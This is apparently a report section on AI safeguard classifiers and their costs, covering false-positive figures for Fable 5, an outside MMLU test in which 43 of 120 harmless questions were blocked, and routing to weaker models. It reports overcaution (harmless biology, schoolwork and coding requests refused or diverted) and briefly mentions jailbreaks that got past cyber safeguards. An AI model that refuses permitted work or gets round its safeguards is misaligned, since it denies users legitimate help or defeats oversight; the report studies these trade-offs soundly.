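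Anthropic has since made some of its restrictions more specific. It lets Claude Opus 5 search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks it from searching compiled programs for them, which attackers do more often.

### How many harmless requests do the safeguards catch?

Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. That figure counts every trigger, right or wrong, so it isn't a false-positive rate. As a made-up example, suppose 40 of 1,000 sessions trigger a safeguard and one of the 1,000 users is dangerous. At least 39 of the triggers affect harmless users. But if 30 of those 39 users asked about subjects that Anthropic means to block for everyone, the company would count only nine of the triggers as mistakes.

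Anthropic uses the narrower definition. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, describes false positives as uses that the classifier isn't meant to block. If a harmless vaccine researcher asks a virology question and it goes to a weaker model, that is therefore a correct detection under the company's policy. The system card reports that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but that the classifier triggers more often than with Opus 5.

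The company also tested Fable 5 on harmless prompts about sensitive subjects. The model refused 0.01% of them without standing instructions and 0.49% with the instructions used in Anthropic's app. A request that Opus 4.8 answered instead would probably not count as a refusal, so these figures are little help in estimating how often harmless users lose access to the stronger model.

The most detailed outside count is *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an unsigned and undated report. Its author sent Fable 5 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of exam questions. The safeguards blocked 43 of them, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120:

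| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

The overall rate of 36% depends on the mix of subjects and isn't an estimate of how often ordinary users had a query blocked. The rates for single subjects are more informative, even with only 15 questions each. They are consistent with Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), which says the company knowingly launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

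In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules about harmless uses. In its own tests, this reduced biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%, but Anthropic didn't publish the rate before or after. Questions about symptoms or schoolwork should now usually reach Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

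Developers also tighten safeguards. After Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cyber requests in the company's coding tool more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more harmless ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both counts over its predecessor, but gives no figures.

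Outside testers can find missed attacks more easily than they can count wrongly blocked requests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found a jailbreak within a few hours that made Fable 5 answer single questions about cyberattacks. After two more days of work, the jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of an attack. Counting wrongly blocked requests requires a representative sample of real requests, which only the company has. Routing also interferes with ordinary evaluations. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations couldn't fully test Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8.

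### Predictable treatment and human review

Users can plan around a fallback only if they know it has happened. At launch, Fable 5's safeguard for advanced AI development was invisible to users. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards take longer to make robust because attackers can probe them, and that invisible ones can be narrower and cause fewer false positives. After criticism, Anthropic said it had chosen the wrong trade-off and made the fallback visible.

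Even a visible fallback can be hard to predict. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including web pages and files, so words the user never typed can trigger a switch. The conversation then stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead.

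Two people may also get different answers to the same question. Anthropic considers how much it trusts an account when it screens requests to Opus 5, and OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. Both practices add an estimate of how likely the particular user is to cause harm, which the safe-completion reward lacks. As a result, users can't learn the rules by comparing answers with someone else, and a mistaken flag affects many later requests.

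Human reviewers can correct some of these mistakes, but their time is limited. If a service received a million requests a day and sent 1% of them to reviewers who spent three minutes on each, the reviews would take 500 hours a day, which would require about 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Few users would wait for a reviewer's decision. These limits are probably why companies tend to review accounts or patterns of use rather than single requests.

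OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes graded responses for developers who build on OpenAI's models. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily limit access while it reviews the case. When a developer gives each user a separate identifier, OpenAI can restrict one person after human review and warnings. Without identifiers, the whole organisation may lose access because of one user. Developers can appeal if they need access back before a seven-day period ends.

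Human approval fits more easily into the work of AI agents, which can pause a task before taking a risky step. OpenAI advises developers whose agents can take sensitive cybersecurity actions to check each action against what the client has authorised, and to have a person approve ambiguous or high-risk changes. If nobody is available to review an action, the agent shouldn't take it. An unattended agent may then wait all night for approval of a harmless change. That delay is less serious than a damaged network, but developers should still take it into account.
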